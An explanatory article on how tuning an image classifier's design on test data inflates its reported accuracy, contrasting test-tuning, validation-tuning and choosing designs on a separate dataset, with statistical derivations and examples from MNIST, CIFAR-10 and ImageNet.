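# Tuning a model's design on one dataset and reporting its accuracy on another: selection bias and test-set reuse in image classification

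## What does it mean to tune a design on one dataset and report it on another?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as a handwritten digit to a numeral from 0 to 9, or a photograph to "frog" or "truck". Researchers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, or equivalently by its error rate, the share it gets wrong. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which contain thousands to many millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. Before training, a researcher chooses the network's design, which includes its size and wiring, the length of training, and the strength of any method used to discourage memorising.

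Researchers usually can't tell in advance which design will do best, so they train several, compare their accuracies, and publish the accuracy of the winner. They may compare the designs on the same images used for the published accuracy, on other images from the same collection, or on a different dataset that takes less compute. The published accuracy looks the same in all three cases, but it is not equally trustworthy.

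### Training, validation and test data

A network's accuracy on its own training images is a poor guide to its quality. *Generalization in Classification*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a program that memorises every training image and its label. The program scores perfectly on the training set but does no better than guessing on new images. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of labelled images that play no part in training. They use the accuracy on this set to estimate the true accuracy, which is the share of correct answers over the whole population of images from the same source and can't be observed directly.

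Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of a classifier's true accuracy only if the test set had no influence on the classifier. Using the test images to choose between designs breaks this condition. The standard remedy is to hold out part of the training data as a validation set, compare designs on it, and leave the test set unused until the end.

Architecture, the size and wiring of the network, is one half of a design. Its simplest element is the number of layers, the successive stages of computation between the image and the answer. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, at four depths on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They chose the remaining settings on validation data, and the average test accuracy was 92.34% for 20 layers, 93.10% for 32, 93.61% for 44 and 93.74% for 56. Each increase in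 depth helped less than the one before, and the last twelve layers added only 0.13 percentage points (pp).

The other half is regularisation, which covers any method that limits overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit chance features of its training images. Dropout, for example, sets a random fraction of the network's internal signals to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot come to depend on a few of them. This fraction is called the dropout rate. A rate of zero has no effect and a rate close to one removes too many signals for the network to learn well, so the best value lies in between and depends on the network and the data. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit becomes too close, also have strengths that must be chosen.

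Tuning a single architecture can produce many candidate designs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tuned one architecture by searching over seven learning rates (the size of each training step), five dropout settings and five strengths of weight decay. These combine to give 175 designs with the same layers.

Choosing a dropout rate on the test set is in principle no better than training the weights on it, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because both fit something to the test images. The difference is how closely they can fit them. When Fregonara and colleagues trained networks directly on the test images to find the worst case, every architecture reached 100% on both of their image benchmarks. A design choice fits the test images much less closely, since it affects the whole network at once and researchers try a few dozen options,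 not millions of weight settings.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

MNIST, which dates from 1994, is a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traces its history. The digits came from a larger American collection. Census Bureau employees had written that collection's training set, and high school students had written its much harder test set. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups so that the new training and test sets would be alike. They prepared 60,000 test digits but kept only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were missing until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. Just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote half of the official test set, and their neat digits contribute little to the total error. The dataset is now very easy, and the best methods get about 99.87% of the test images right,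 making 13 mistakes.

CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the official split as 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Researchers selected the images from Tiny Images, a noisy collection of 80 million images from internet search engines, and paid students to check the labels. Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 has an official validation set, so anyone who wants one must set aside some of the training images.

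ImageNet is much larger. The full database holds over 14 million photographs, but the name usually refers to the subset used for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which since 2012 has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so competitors sent their predictions to a server for scoring. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of benchmarks, still lists the labels as withheld.

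In practice, ImageNet's validation set usually serves as its test set. The test server accepted only a limited number of submissions, while anyone could check a network against the validation images as often as they liked, and according to Recht and colleagues, most publications report accuracy on the validation set. Many researchers also use it to develop architectures and tune settings. Fregonara and colleagues found this double use in widely known code. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, scores the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best-scoring version, which amounts to choosing the length of training by the score that will be reported. The public code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels these images "test" in its printed output.

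### Three procedures

Suppose a researcher has 30 candidate designs with different depths and dropout rates and wants to publish an accuracy on CIFAR-10, the target benchmark. There are three ways to do this.

- Procedure A, test-tuning: train all 30 designs on the CIFAR-10 training images, score each on the 10,000 test images, and report the highest score.
- Procedure B, validation-tuning: set aside, for instance, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation split. Train all 30 designs on the other 45,000, pick the one with the highest validation accuracy, and score that one design, once, on the test images.
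- Procedure C, a separate development dataset: train and compare all 30 designs on another dataset, such as MNIST. Take the winning design, train it afresh on CIFAR-10, and report its CIFAR-10 test accuracy.

Let acc(d, S) be the accuracy of design d on a set of images S, after training on the matching training data. Procedures A, B and C all report acc(d, test) for the design they pick, and differ only in the images they use to pick it. Procedure A picks the d that maximises acc(d, test), so the accuracy it reports is that maximum. Procedure B picks the d that maximises acc(d, validation), and procedure C picks the d that maximises acc(d, development dataset).

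Procedure C transfers only the design, unlike pretraining, where a network learns its weights on one dataset and continues training on another. Some of the design has to change between datasets. MNIST images have one grey channel and CIFAR-10 images have three colour channels, so the network needs a different input stage, but the depth, width, dropout rate and weight decay can all stay the same.

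People use procedure C because it saves time and resources. *Learning Mobile Manipulation (2022)*, a thesis that uses MNIST for trial runs in image reconstruction, explains that the digits let researchers try many architectures quickly without acquiring a large dataset. Similarly, Recht and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 is small enough for many researchers to develop models on it, whereas many groups long lacked the resources to try new architectures on ImageNet. Searches take many training runs even on small datasets. Fregonara and colleagues, for example, trained 7,200 networks for each of their benchmarks.

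Papers seldom use only one of these procedures. A group may choose the depth on CIFAR-10, tune weight decay on a split held out from the ImageNet training images, and then use the official validation images to decide when to stop training, so its reported score reflects all three. Procedure B also has a practical problem on ImageNet, because the held-out split comes from a slightly different population than the official validation images. The training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo site Flickr.

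Reusing the test set also compromises procedure B. *Generalization in Classification* describes a researcher who does everything properly, reports a test accuracy, and then thinks of a better model. The second model is not independent of the test set, because the researcher already knows how the first one scored on it.

### An inflated score, a poor choice and an unfair comparison

Complaints about tuning on the wrong data tend to run together three separate faults.

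Inflation is the reported test accuracy minus the same model's true accuracy on new data from the same source. In a single case, the gap may be luck, good or bad. Selection bias is the part of the gap that does not average out over many cases, and it arises because the model was chosen using the reported score or a related one.

Regret is the true accuracy of the best available design minus the true accuracy of the chosen one, both on the target benchmark. Suppose two designs have true accuracies of 94.0% and 94.3%, and the weaker one wins with a lucky test score of 94.4%. The reported accuracy is inflated by 0.4 pp, which misleads readers of the paper. The regret is 0.3 pp, the accuracy lost by anyone who deploys the weaker design instead of the better one.

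A design that isn't the best on the second dataset can still be almost as accurate there as the best one. Yadav and Bottou compared networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of various sizes. The best network had 700 hidden units on the official MNIST test set and 1,100 on the 50,000 reconstructed digits. But all the networks with 300 to 1,100 units performed very similarly on both sets, and the differences on the official set were not statistically significant. Choosing 700 units based on the official set therefore lost almost no accuracy on the reconstructed digits.

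Comparing two methods is unfair when researchers tuned them differently, and the difference in tuning can change which one ranks higher. In the CIFAR-10 results of Fregonara and colleagues, a 44-layer ResNet averaged 93.61% with validation-tuning and a VGG network, an older type, averaged 93.58%. With test-tuning the figures were 93.73% and 93.71%. The ResNet is slightly ahead under either procedure, but the test-tuned VGG beats the validation-tuned ResNet by 93.71% to 93.61%. These margins are smaller than the variation from one run to the next, so they matter little, but a paper's results table would still put one network in bold. Unequal tuning effort can also make a comparison unfair. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lorenzo Brigato and others in which a plain baseline beat several specialised methods after careful tuning of three settings on a validation split.

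Any of these faults can occur without the others. If every method in a table has had the same test-tuning, all the scores may be too high by a similar amount and the ranking may still be correct. A design chosen on MNIST may suit CIFAR-10 badly, giving large regret, while its CIFAR-10 score accurately reflects its poor performance. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) treats the corresponding tasks separately. Inflation is a failure of model evaluation, regret is a failure of model selection, and an unfair comparison is a failure of algorithm selection.

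### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

Even a score with no selection behind it is uncertain, because the test images are only a sample. Let p be the classifier's true accuracy and n the number of test images. Each image is a trial that comes out right with probability p, and the variance of one such trial is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the measured accuracy, its typical distance from the true one, is

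SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The formula gives the same standard error for an error rate as for an accuracy, since swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result. About 95% of the time, the measurement falls within roughly two standard errors of the true value. For an MNIST classifier with a 1% error rate, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 pp, so the error rate is known to within about 0.2 pp. Yadav and Bottou express this as 100 misclassified images, plus or minus 20.

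The same arithmetic for typical accuracies on the other datasets gives the following.

| Images scored | n | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test set | 10,000 | 99% | 0.10 pp | ± 0.20 pp |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 94% | 0.24 pp | ± 0.47 pp |
| CIFAR-10 validation split | 5,000 | 94% | 0.34 pp | ± 0.66 pp |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 80% | 0.18 pp | ± 0.35 pp |

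Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. The uncertainty is greatest at an accuracy of 50%, where 10,000 images give a range of about ± 1 pp. These ranges rely on a normal approximation, which slightly understates the uncertainty. *Generalization in Classification* instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, and gives roughly 15,000 as the number of images needed for 1 pp at 95% confidence.

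Many differences between designs are small compared with these ranges. The 0.13 pp gap between the 44-layer and 56-layer ResNets is about half of one standard error on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the standard error is larger on a validation split half that size. Two networks scored on the same images are easier to tell apart than their separate ranges suggest, because an image that both misclassify has no effect on the difference in accuracy.

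The formula also treats the trained network as fixed. Training the same design again from different random starting weights gives a slightly different accuracy, and this variation adds to the sampling error in the table. More importantly, the range is valid only for a single classifier chosen without using the test images. Under procedure A, the selected score tends to be higher than the true accuracy, because the highest of 30 scores is more likely than the others to have benefited from chance. This bias grows with the number of designs tried.

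## Why does picking the best score inflate it?

If a researcher following procedure A lists k designs before scoring any of them on the n test images, each score is an unbiased estimate of that design's true accuracy. But the highest of the k scores is biased upward, because the researcher picked it for being high.

### How luck helps a design win

The score of design i has two parts,

s_i = p_i + e_i,

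where p_i is the design's true accuracy and e_i is its sampling error, which depends on which images happened to land in the test set. Fregonara and colleagues split a score in the same way and treat the second part as an accidental bias of the dataset. Over many test sets of the same size, e_i averages to zero, and its typical size is the standard error σ.

A design can score highest because its p_i is high, its e_i is high or both, and the researcher sees only the sum. The winner is therefore more likely than the other designs to have had a positive error. Suppose three designs have the same true accuracy and independent errors, each positive half the time. The winner is the design with the largest error, which is negative only if all three are, one time in eight. On average the winner's error is 0.85 standard errors above zero, or 0.20 pp on the CIFAR-10 test set at an accuracy of 94%.

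The bias does not require the designs to be equally accurate or their errors to be independent. Let b be the design with the highest true accuracy, p_b. The highest score is never lower than b's score, so its average is at least p_b, while the winner's true accuracy is at most p_b. On average, then, the winner's score is at least as high as its true accuracy, and it is strictly higher whenever some other design has a chance of outscoring b.

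Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also makes the usual error bars unreliable. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) warns that with 20 classifiers it may be impossible to rule out that at least one received a misleading score. If the 20 errors are independent, the chance that at least one true accuracy falls outside its 95% range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Procedure A favours scores that are misleadingly high.

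### The expected maximum of k equal designs

The simplest case to calculate is one where all k designs have the same true accuracy p and independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's expected score is then p + m_k σ, where m_k is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula that reduces, for the largest draw, to

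m_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of a single draw at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The factor Φ(x)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 draws all fall below x, and the factor k appears because any of the k draws could be the largest. The integral has no simple solution for general k, so people evaluate it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to do this and tabulates the results up to k = 200.

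| Designs tried (k) | m_k | √(2 ln k) | Inflation on MNIST at 99% | Inflation on CIFAR-10 at 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.15 pp | 0.37 pp |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 0.20 pp | 0.49 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.25 pp | 0.60 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.32 pp | 0.77 pp |

The √(2 ln k) column is a common rule of thumb, and a short proof shows that it is an upper bound. For any positive t, exp(t · largest draw) is at most the sum of exp(t · draw) over all k draws, and that sum averages k·exp(t²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so exp(t·m_k) ≤ k·exp(t²/2), where m_k is the average largest draw. Taking logarithms gives m_k ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The rule has the right shape but is much too high for short lists. For four designs it gives 1.67, while the exact value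 is 1.03.

Inflation grows very slowly with the number of designs. A search over about 30,000 designs inflates the best score only twice as much as a search over 30. Test-set size matters much more, because a test set a quarter as large doubles σ and therefore the inflation.

If 100 designs all have a true accuracy of 99% on MNIST, each network misclassifies about 100 of the 10,000 test images, give or take 10. The luckiest of the 100 does about 2.5 standard errors better, with roughly 75 mistakes, so the researcher reports 99.25%. This result is fairly predictable, since the winner's score lies between 99.2% and 99.3% in about four cases out of five. The inflation is only 0.25 pp, but it makes the reported error rate a quarter lower than the true one. The usual 95% range around the reported score, 99.08% to 99.42%, doesn't include the true accuracy.

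### Errors that the designs share

These figures assume that every design has its own independent luck, which is unrealistic when all of them face the same images. If the test set happens to contain many smudged digits, nearly every network scores a little worse. The sampling error therefore has a shared part and an individual part,

e_i = c + u_i,

where c is the same for all designs. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two designs. The shared part then has variance ρσ², and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

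Adding c to every score raises or lowers them all equally, so it has no influence on which design wins, and it averages to zero over test sets. Only the individual parts compete. The expected inflation becomes

m_k σ √(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.75, the square root is one half, so the inflation halves. In the MNIST example, the winner's reported accuracy is about 99.12% instead of 99.25%. At a correlation of one, all the designs get the same images right, so picking the best score doesn't inflate it.

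If two networks each make 100 mistakes on MNIST and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, they share about 75 of those mistakes. There are then about 50 images that only one of them gets right, compared with about 198 if their errors were independent. A researcher can count such images directly, without calculating the correlation. If two equally accurate networks differ in this way on a fraction q of the test set, the difference between their scores has variance q/n. Half of that variance comes from each network's individual error, which therefore has a standard error of √(q/(2n)). For 50 images out of 10,000 this gives 0.05 pp, half the 0.1 pp standard error of a single score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the same calculation to estimate the noise when a language model rewrites its own instructions several times and keeps the version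 that scores best.

Ignoring the shared part can lead to a large overestimate of the inflation. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, studied a search program that tried dozens of models for tabular data and picked the one that scored best on the test rows. They predicted an inflation of 1.30 pp from the single-score standard error and √(2 ln k), but measured 0.27 pp, and they attribute the gap mainly to the shared rows. Part of the gap comes from using √(2 ln k), which is 2.72 for the roughly 40 candidates they assumed, instead of m_k, which is 2.16. Using m_k lowers the prediction to about 1.0 pp.

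The shared error, c, still affects the published number. At a correlation of 0.75, c has a standard error of 0.87σ, so on MNIST all the scores may be nearly 0.1 percentage points too high or too low together. This error is as likely to raise the scores as to lower them, so it isn't selection bias, and trying fewer designs doesn't remove it.

### When the designs really differ

Expected inflation is greatest when all the designs are equally accurate. The winner is then the design whose score has the largest error, and the winner's error can never be larger than that. This is also the only case in which selection achieves nothing, because every design is equally good and the regret is always zero.

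When designs differ in true accuracy, a strong one can win without much luck. According to Fregonara and colleagues, a comparison of two designs is reliable if the difference in their true accuracies is larger than the difference in their chance errors.

Picking the best score inflates it less when the candidates' true values are further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports simulations of three alternatives whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. At a distance of zero, the winner is overestimated by 0.85 standard errors. At one standard error, the overestimate is 0.54 and the best alternative wins 73% of the time. At two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%, and at three they are 0.07 and 98%. The original 2006 paper understated the effect because of a simulation error, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a distance of one standard error.

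For longer lists, Hu and Tang treat the true values as normally distributed too. Let τ be the standard deviation of the designs' true accuracies, and keep the sampling errors independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest one is on average m_k √(τ² + σ²) above the mean. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. The rest, σ²/(τ² + σ²), is luck, so the expected inflation is

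m_k σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

The table applies this to 30 designs on the CIFAR-10 test set, with accuracies around 94% and therefore σ = 0.24 pp.

| Spread of true accuracies (τ) | Inflation | Winner's true lead over the average design | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 pp | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 pp | 0.37 pp | 0.26 pp | 0.15 pp |
| 0.5 pp | 0.21 pp | 0.92 pp | 0.10 pp |
| 1.0 pp | 0.11 pp | 1.99 pp | 0.06 pp |

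With a spread of 0.2 pp, the winner's score is on average 0.63 pp above the mean of the list, and more than half of that lead is luck. With a spread of 1 pp, almost all of the lead is real. As the designs become more different, inflation falls steadily, while regret, the accuracy lost by trusting the test scores, rises and then falls. Regret peaks at only about 0.15 pp, when τ is about 0.8 standard errors.

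So the highest score can be a poor estimate and still a good basis for a choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for randomised experiments. Picking the best treatment only requires the right ranking, so the uncorrected estimates should do well at that, but they are too optimistic as a forecast of what the chosen treatment will achieve. The winner's score minus the best available true accuracy equals the inflation minus the regret. By the earlier argument about design b, this difference is never negative on average, so under procedure A the average regret can't exceed the average inflation.

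The normal model can overestimate how much of the winner's lead is real when a few candidates fail badly. Hu and Tang found this in cases where some of the rewritten instructions were catastrophic. A search over network designs can have the same problem. One learning rate that is far too high can ruin a network and greatly increase the measured spread, but it doesn't increase the differences among the good designs at the top.

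A design's true accuracy varies a little with its random starting weights, so whether a good start counts as luck depends on what the researcher claims. If the researcher publishes the winning network itself, its good start is a real advantage that will persist on new images. If the claim is about the design, which others will train afresh, that advantage disappears and counts as inflation. Fregonara and colleagues tuned the random starting point along with other settings, so their selected networks could benefit from both kinds of luck.

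### A guarantee that covers every design

The expected inflation is an average, and it rests on assumptions about the errors. Hoeffding's inequality leads to a guarantee with far weaker assumptions. For one design chosen without the test images, the probability that its score is wrong by ε or more, in either direction, is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. With k designs, the probability that any of the scores is wrong by ε or more is therefore at most

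2k exp(−2nε²).

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, use an expression of this form for a whole set of classifiers. Setting it equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k scores is within ε of its true accuracy, including the winner's, however the researcher picked it. For k = 1,000 designs, n = 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε = √(ln(40,000)/20,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

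The same guarantee is 1.4 pp for one design and 3.0 pp for a million. It grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm. Guaranteeing 1 pp for 1,000 designs takes about 53,000 images, roughly three times as many as for one design. The guarantee also limits regret, because the winner's true accuracy is at most 2ε below that of the best design. The winner's true accuracy is at most ε below its score, its score is at least as high as the best design's, and the best design's score is at most ε below its true accuracy.

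This analysis assumes that the researcher fixes the list of designs before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a design only if the test images did not influence it. If the researcher writes later designs in response to earlier scores, the error can grow with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n), as Hardt and Recht show.

On MNIST, the 2.3 pp guarantee is about seven times the expected inflation of 0.32 pp for 1,000 equally accurate designs. Some of the difference is because the expected inflation is an average, while the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000 scores at once, in both directions, on 95% of test sets. For independent normal errors, the stricter requirement raises the figure from 3.24 to 4.05 standard errors, or from 0.32 pp to 0.40 pp.

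Most of the rest comes from the variance that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. The inequality uses only the fact that each answer is right or wrong, so it must cover a classifier that is right half the time. That classifier's standard error on 10,000 images is 0.5 pp, five times that of a classifier with 99% accuracy. The larger standard error raises 0.40 pp to about 2.0 pp. The remaining 0.3 pp arises because the formula holds for any sample size and any dependence between the designs.

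The bound is therefore much tighter on a hard task. For 1,000 designs with a true accuracy of 50%, the expected inflation is 1.6 pp, not far below the bound of 2.3 pp. On an easy task, a bound that accounts for the variance is tighter than Hoeffding's. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's, gives about 0.5 pp for 1,000 designs with a true accuracy of 99% and the same 10,000 images.

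## If the design was chosen on a different dataset, can the reported score still be biased?

A researcher who follows procedure C might pick a design on MNIST and report its accuracy on CIFAR-10. That accuracy is unbiased if the CIFAR-10 test images had no influence on the choice. The drawback is regret, because the best design for digits may not be the best one for photographs. In published work, this condition is often only partly met, because the test images, or scores on them, can influence the researcher indirectly.

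### Why a frozen design gets an unbiased score

Recall that a design's score is its true accuracy plus a sampling error, s_i = p_i + e_i, and let c be the design that the researcher picks. The average error in the published score is

E[e_c] = Σ P(c = i) · E[e_i | c = i].

The sum is over all candidate designs. P(c = i) is the probability that design i is chosen, and E[e_i | c = i] is its average sampling error when it is chosen.

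Under procedure A, a design tends to win when its sampling error is high, so these conditional averages are mostly positive. Under procedure C, the winner depends only on the development images. Design 7 winning on MNIST gives no information about whether the CIFAR-10 test set happens to contain many pictures that suit design 7, so each conditional average is zero and the sum is also zero.

The CIFAR-10 score would be right on average however good or bad the choice of design, whether the researcher compared 20,000 designs on MNIST or picked one at random. Its standard error would also be the usual one, 0.24 pp at 94% accuracy, because the researcher evaluated only one design on the test images.

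The argument holds only if the researcher fixes every part of the design before scoring it on the target test set and publishes the score however it turns out. The test images must also be a fresh sample, with no copies among the images used to choose the design or train the model.

Testing the winner on a second dataset does not remove the bias from its score on the development dataset. A network that won a search on CIFAR-10 test images has an inflated CIFAR-10 score, even if its ImageNet score in the same table is unbiased.

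### What the choice costs

Suppose ten designs have true CIFAR-10 accuracies with a standard deviation τ of 1 pp, and the researcher ranks them by an MNIST score that has a correlation of 0.5 with those accuracies. Measured from the average, and in units of τ, a design's CIFAR-10 accuracy is

r z + √(1 − r²) w,

where r is the correlation, z is the standardised MNIST score, and w is the part of the CIFAR-10 accuracy that MNIST doesn't predict. The highest of ten values of z is 1.54 on average. The winner's w averages zero, because the MNIST ranking takes no account of it. The winner's average lead over the ten designs is therefore

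r m_k τ = 0.5 × 1.54 × 1 pp = 0.77 pp.

A perfect choice would have gained 1.54 pp, so the regret is also 0.77 pp. The table compares this procedure with the others for the same ten designs, assuming accuracies around 94% and independent sampling errors.

| How the researcher picks | Winner's true lead | Regret | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10,000 test images | 1.50 pp | 0.04 pp | 0.08 pp |
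| B: 5,000 validation images | 1.46 pp | 0.08 pp | 0 |
| C: development dataset, r = 0.9 | 1.38 pp | 0.15 pp | 0 |
| C: development dataset, r = 0.5 | 0.77 pp | 0.77 pp | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 1.54 pp | 0 |

Test-tuning does well here because the designs differ so much. Procedure C gives an unbiased score for a clearly worse network. Procedure B's score is also unbiased, and B loses almost no accuracy, so the main reason to prefer C is that B takes too much compute or needs data the researcher doesn't have yet. If the designs are nearly equally good, with a spread of 0.1 pp, the regret under C at r = 0.5 is only 0.08 pp.

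The value of r depends on the two datasets and on the designs compared, and it can be negative. When it is negative, the chosen design is worse than average, but its score is still unbiased.

### How papers have reused designs across datasets

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* and explored it first on MNIST. They trained four sizes of network, dropping 50% of the hidden units and 20% of the pixels, and used cross-validation to choose a cap on the size of the weights. The best published result for a plain network was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images, and dropout reduced this to about 110.

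They then reused the same training settings to sort Reuters news stories into 50 topics, where dropout cut the error from 31.05% to 29.62%. For speech recognition, they kept most of their MNIST fine-tuning settings but changed the number of passes through the data and the momentum (how far each training step continues the previous ones). For CIFAR-10, ImageNet and speech, they compared many architectures and chose among them on a held-out validation set. They kept the dropout rate for hidden units at 0.5 throughout because more extreme rates tended to do worse. So the 2012 paper mostly reused the regularisation and retuned the architecture.

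In *Maxout Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues tested networks built from maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. They tuned the settings on the last 10,000 training images of MNIST and on validation images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed by Google Street View. For their fourth dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, they ran short of time and reused nearly all the settings that had worked on CIFAR-10. The test error on CIFAR-100 was 38.57%, against 42.51% for the best earlier method.

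That score was a record, but the borrowed settings may have caused some regret. A year later, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) reported a lower error on CIFAR-100, 37.20%, for a network without maxout units. On CIFAR-10, where Goodfellow and colleagues had tuned properly, maxout had the lower error, 11.68% against 12.61%. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the borrowed settings raised maxout's error on CIFAR-100.

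Later papers borrowed from this one. *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units* (2013) kept every setting of the maxout networks to make the results comparable. It cross-validated only its own new parameter, in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, and reported results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (2015) applied its earlier settings to SVHN and re-tuned only the schedule for reducing the learning rate.

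*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) applied procedure C on a large scale. A search program designed a "cell", a small block of layers that a network repeats many times with different weights. The program trained 20,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes each and scored them on 5,000 images held out from the training set. The researchers then trained the best 250 to completion and picked the best one. The search took four days on 500 graphics processors.

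A network built from more copies of the winning cell and trained from scratch on ImageNet classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published network designed by people.

*Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search with Almost No Training* (2020) calls it common to search for an architecture on CIFAR-10 and transfer it to other datasets. *ASAP* (2019), for example, transfers a cell found on CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and five smaller datasets.

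### Images that appear twice

If some of the target test images are also in the development dataset, the researcher has partly chosen the design on them. The effect on the choice is small. Suppose the researcher scores designs on n_D development images, of which m also appear among the n_T target test images. For equally accurate designs, the inflation is at most a fraction

m / √(n_D n_T)

of what procedure A would produce, reaching that limit if every design gives the same answers on the shared images after both trainings. With 137 shared images and two scoring sets of 10,000, the fraction is 1.4%. For 30 designs on CIFAR-10 that is less than 0.01 pp.

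Copies do more harm when a network trains on them, because it can memorise the answer. The figure of 137 comes from *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), which searched for images shared between the ImageNet training set and twelve other datasets. Its deliberately cautious detector, which raised some false alarms, flagged 1.37% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.29% of the CIFAR-100 ones. These duplicates matter for networks that start from ImageNet weights, but the effect was slight. Leaving them out lowered the best accuracy from 98.04% to 98.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.7% to 87.5% on CIFAR-100.

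*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed just under 50,000 images from a collection of 300 million before pretraining because they matched test images in the target datasets. Further checks showed that near-duplicates barely affected the results.

Copies within the target benchmark itself are more common. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on each CIFAR training set and used it to find the training image most similar to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 consecutive pairs that were clearly different. In total, 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and about 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate in the training or test set. Most duplicates were the same photograph with a change of colour, position or scale. A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a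 copy in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set.

Barz and Denzler replaced the test images that had copies in the training set with new pictures from the same source and tested six architectures again. The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 pp on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 pp on CIFAR-100. Memorisation explains only part of the CIFAR-10 rise. Removing the duplicates without replacing them would have raised the ResNet's error from 5.26% to about 5.4%. With the replacements, it rose to 5.77%. The ResNet therefore got roughly one in six of the new pictures wrong, so they were harder than the typical original. By the same calculation, the duplicates account for about 2.3 pp of the ResNet's 3.2 pp rise on CIFAR-100.

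This inflates scores under procedures A, B and C, because all three train the final network on the target's own training images. It had little effect on the ranking of the six architectures. The order did not change on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 two networks that had been 0.01 pp apart swapped places. The two CIFAR datasets share no images, so as far as duplicates are concerned, researchers can safely use one to develop designs for the other.

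Estimates of the overlap between training and test sets depend on what counts as a copy. Recht and colleagues counted two pictures of the same object in the same pose as near-duplicates. They put the share of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 at 8% and the effect on accuracy at about 0.6 pp. Other benchmarks have duplicates too. In *Training on test data* (2019), a researcher removed 5.98% of the test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format, and the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 82.9% to 82.0%. In ImageNet, 797 validation images also appear in the training set, according to an earlier study discussed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

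### Target scores that influence the design

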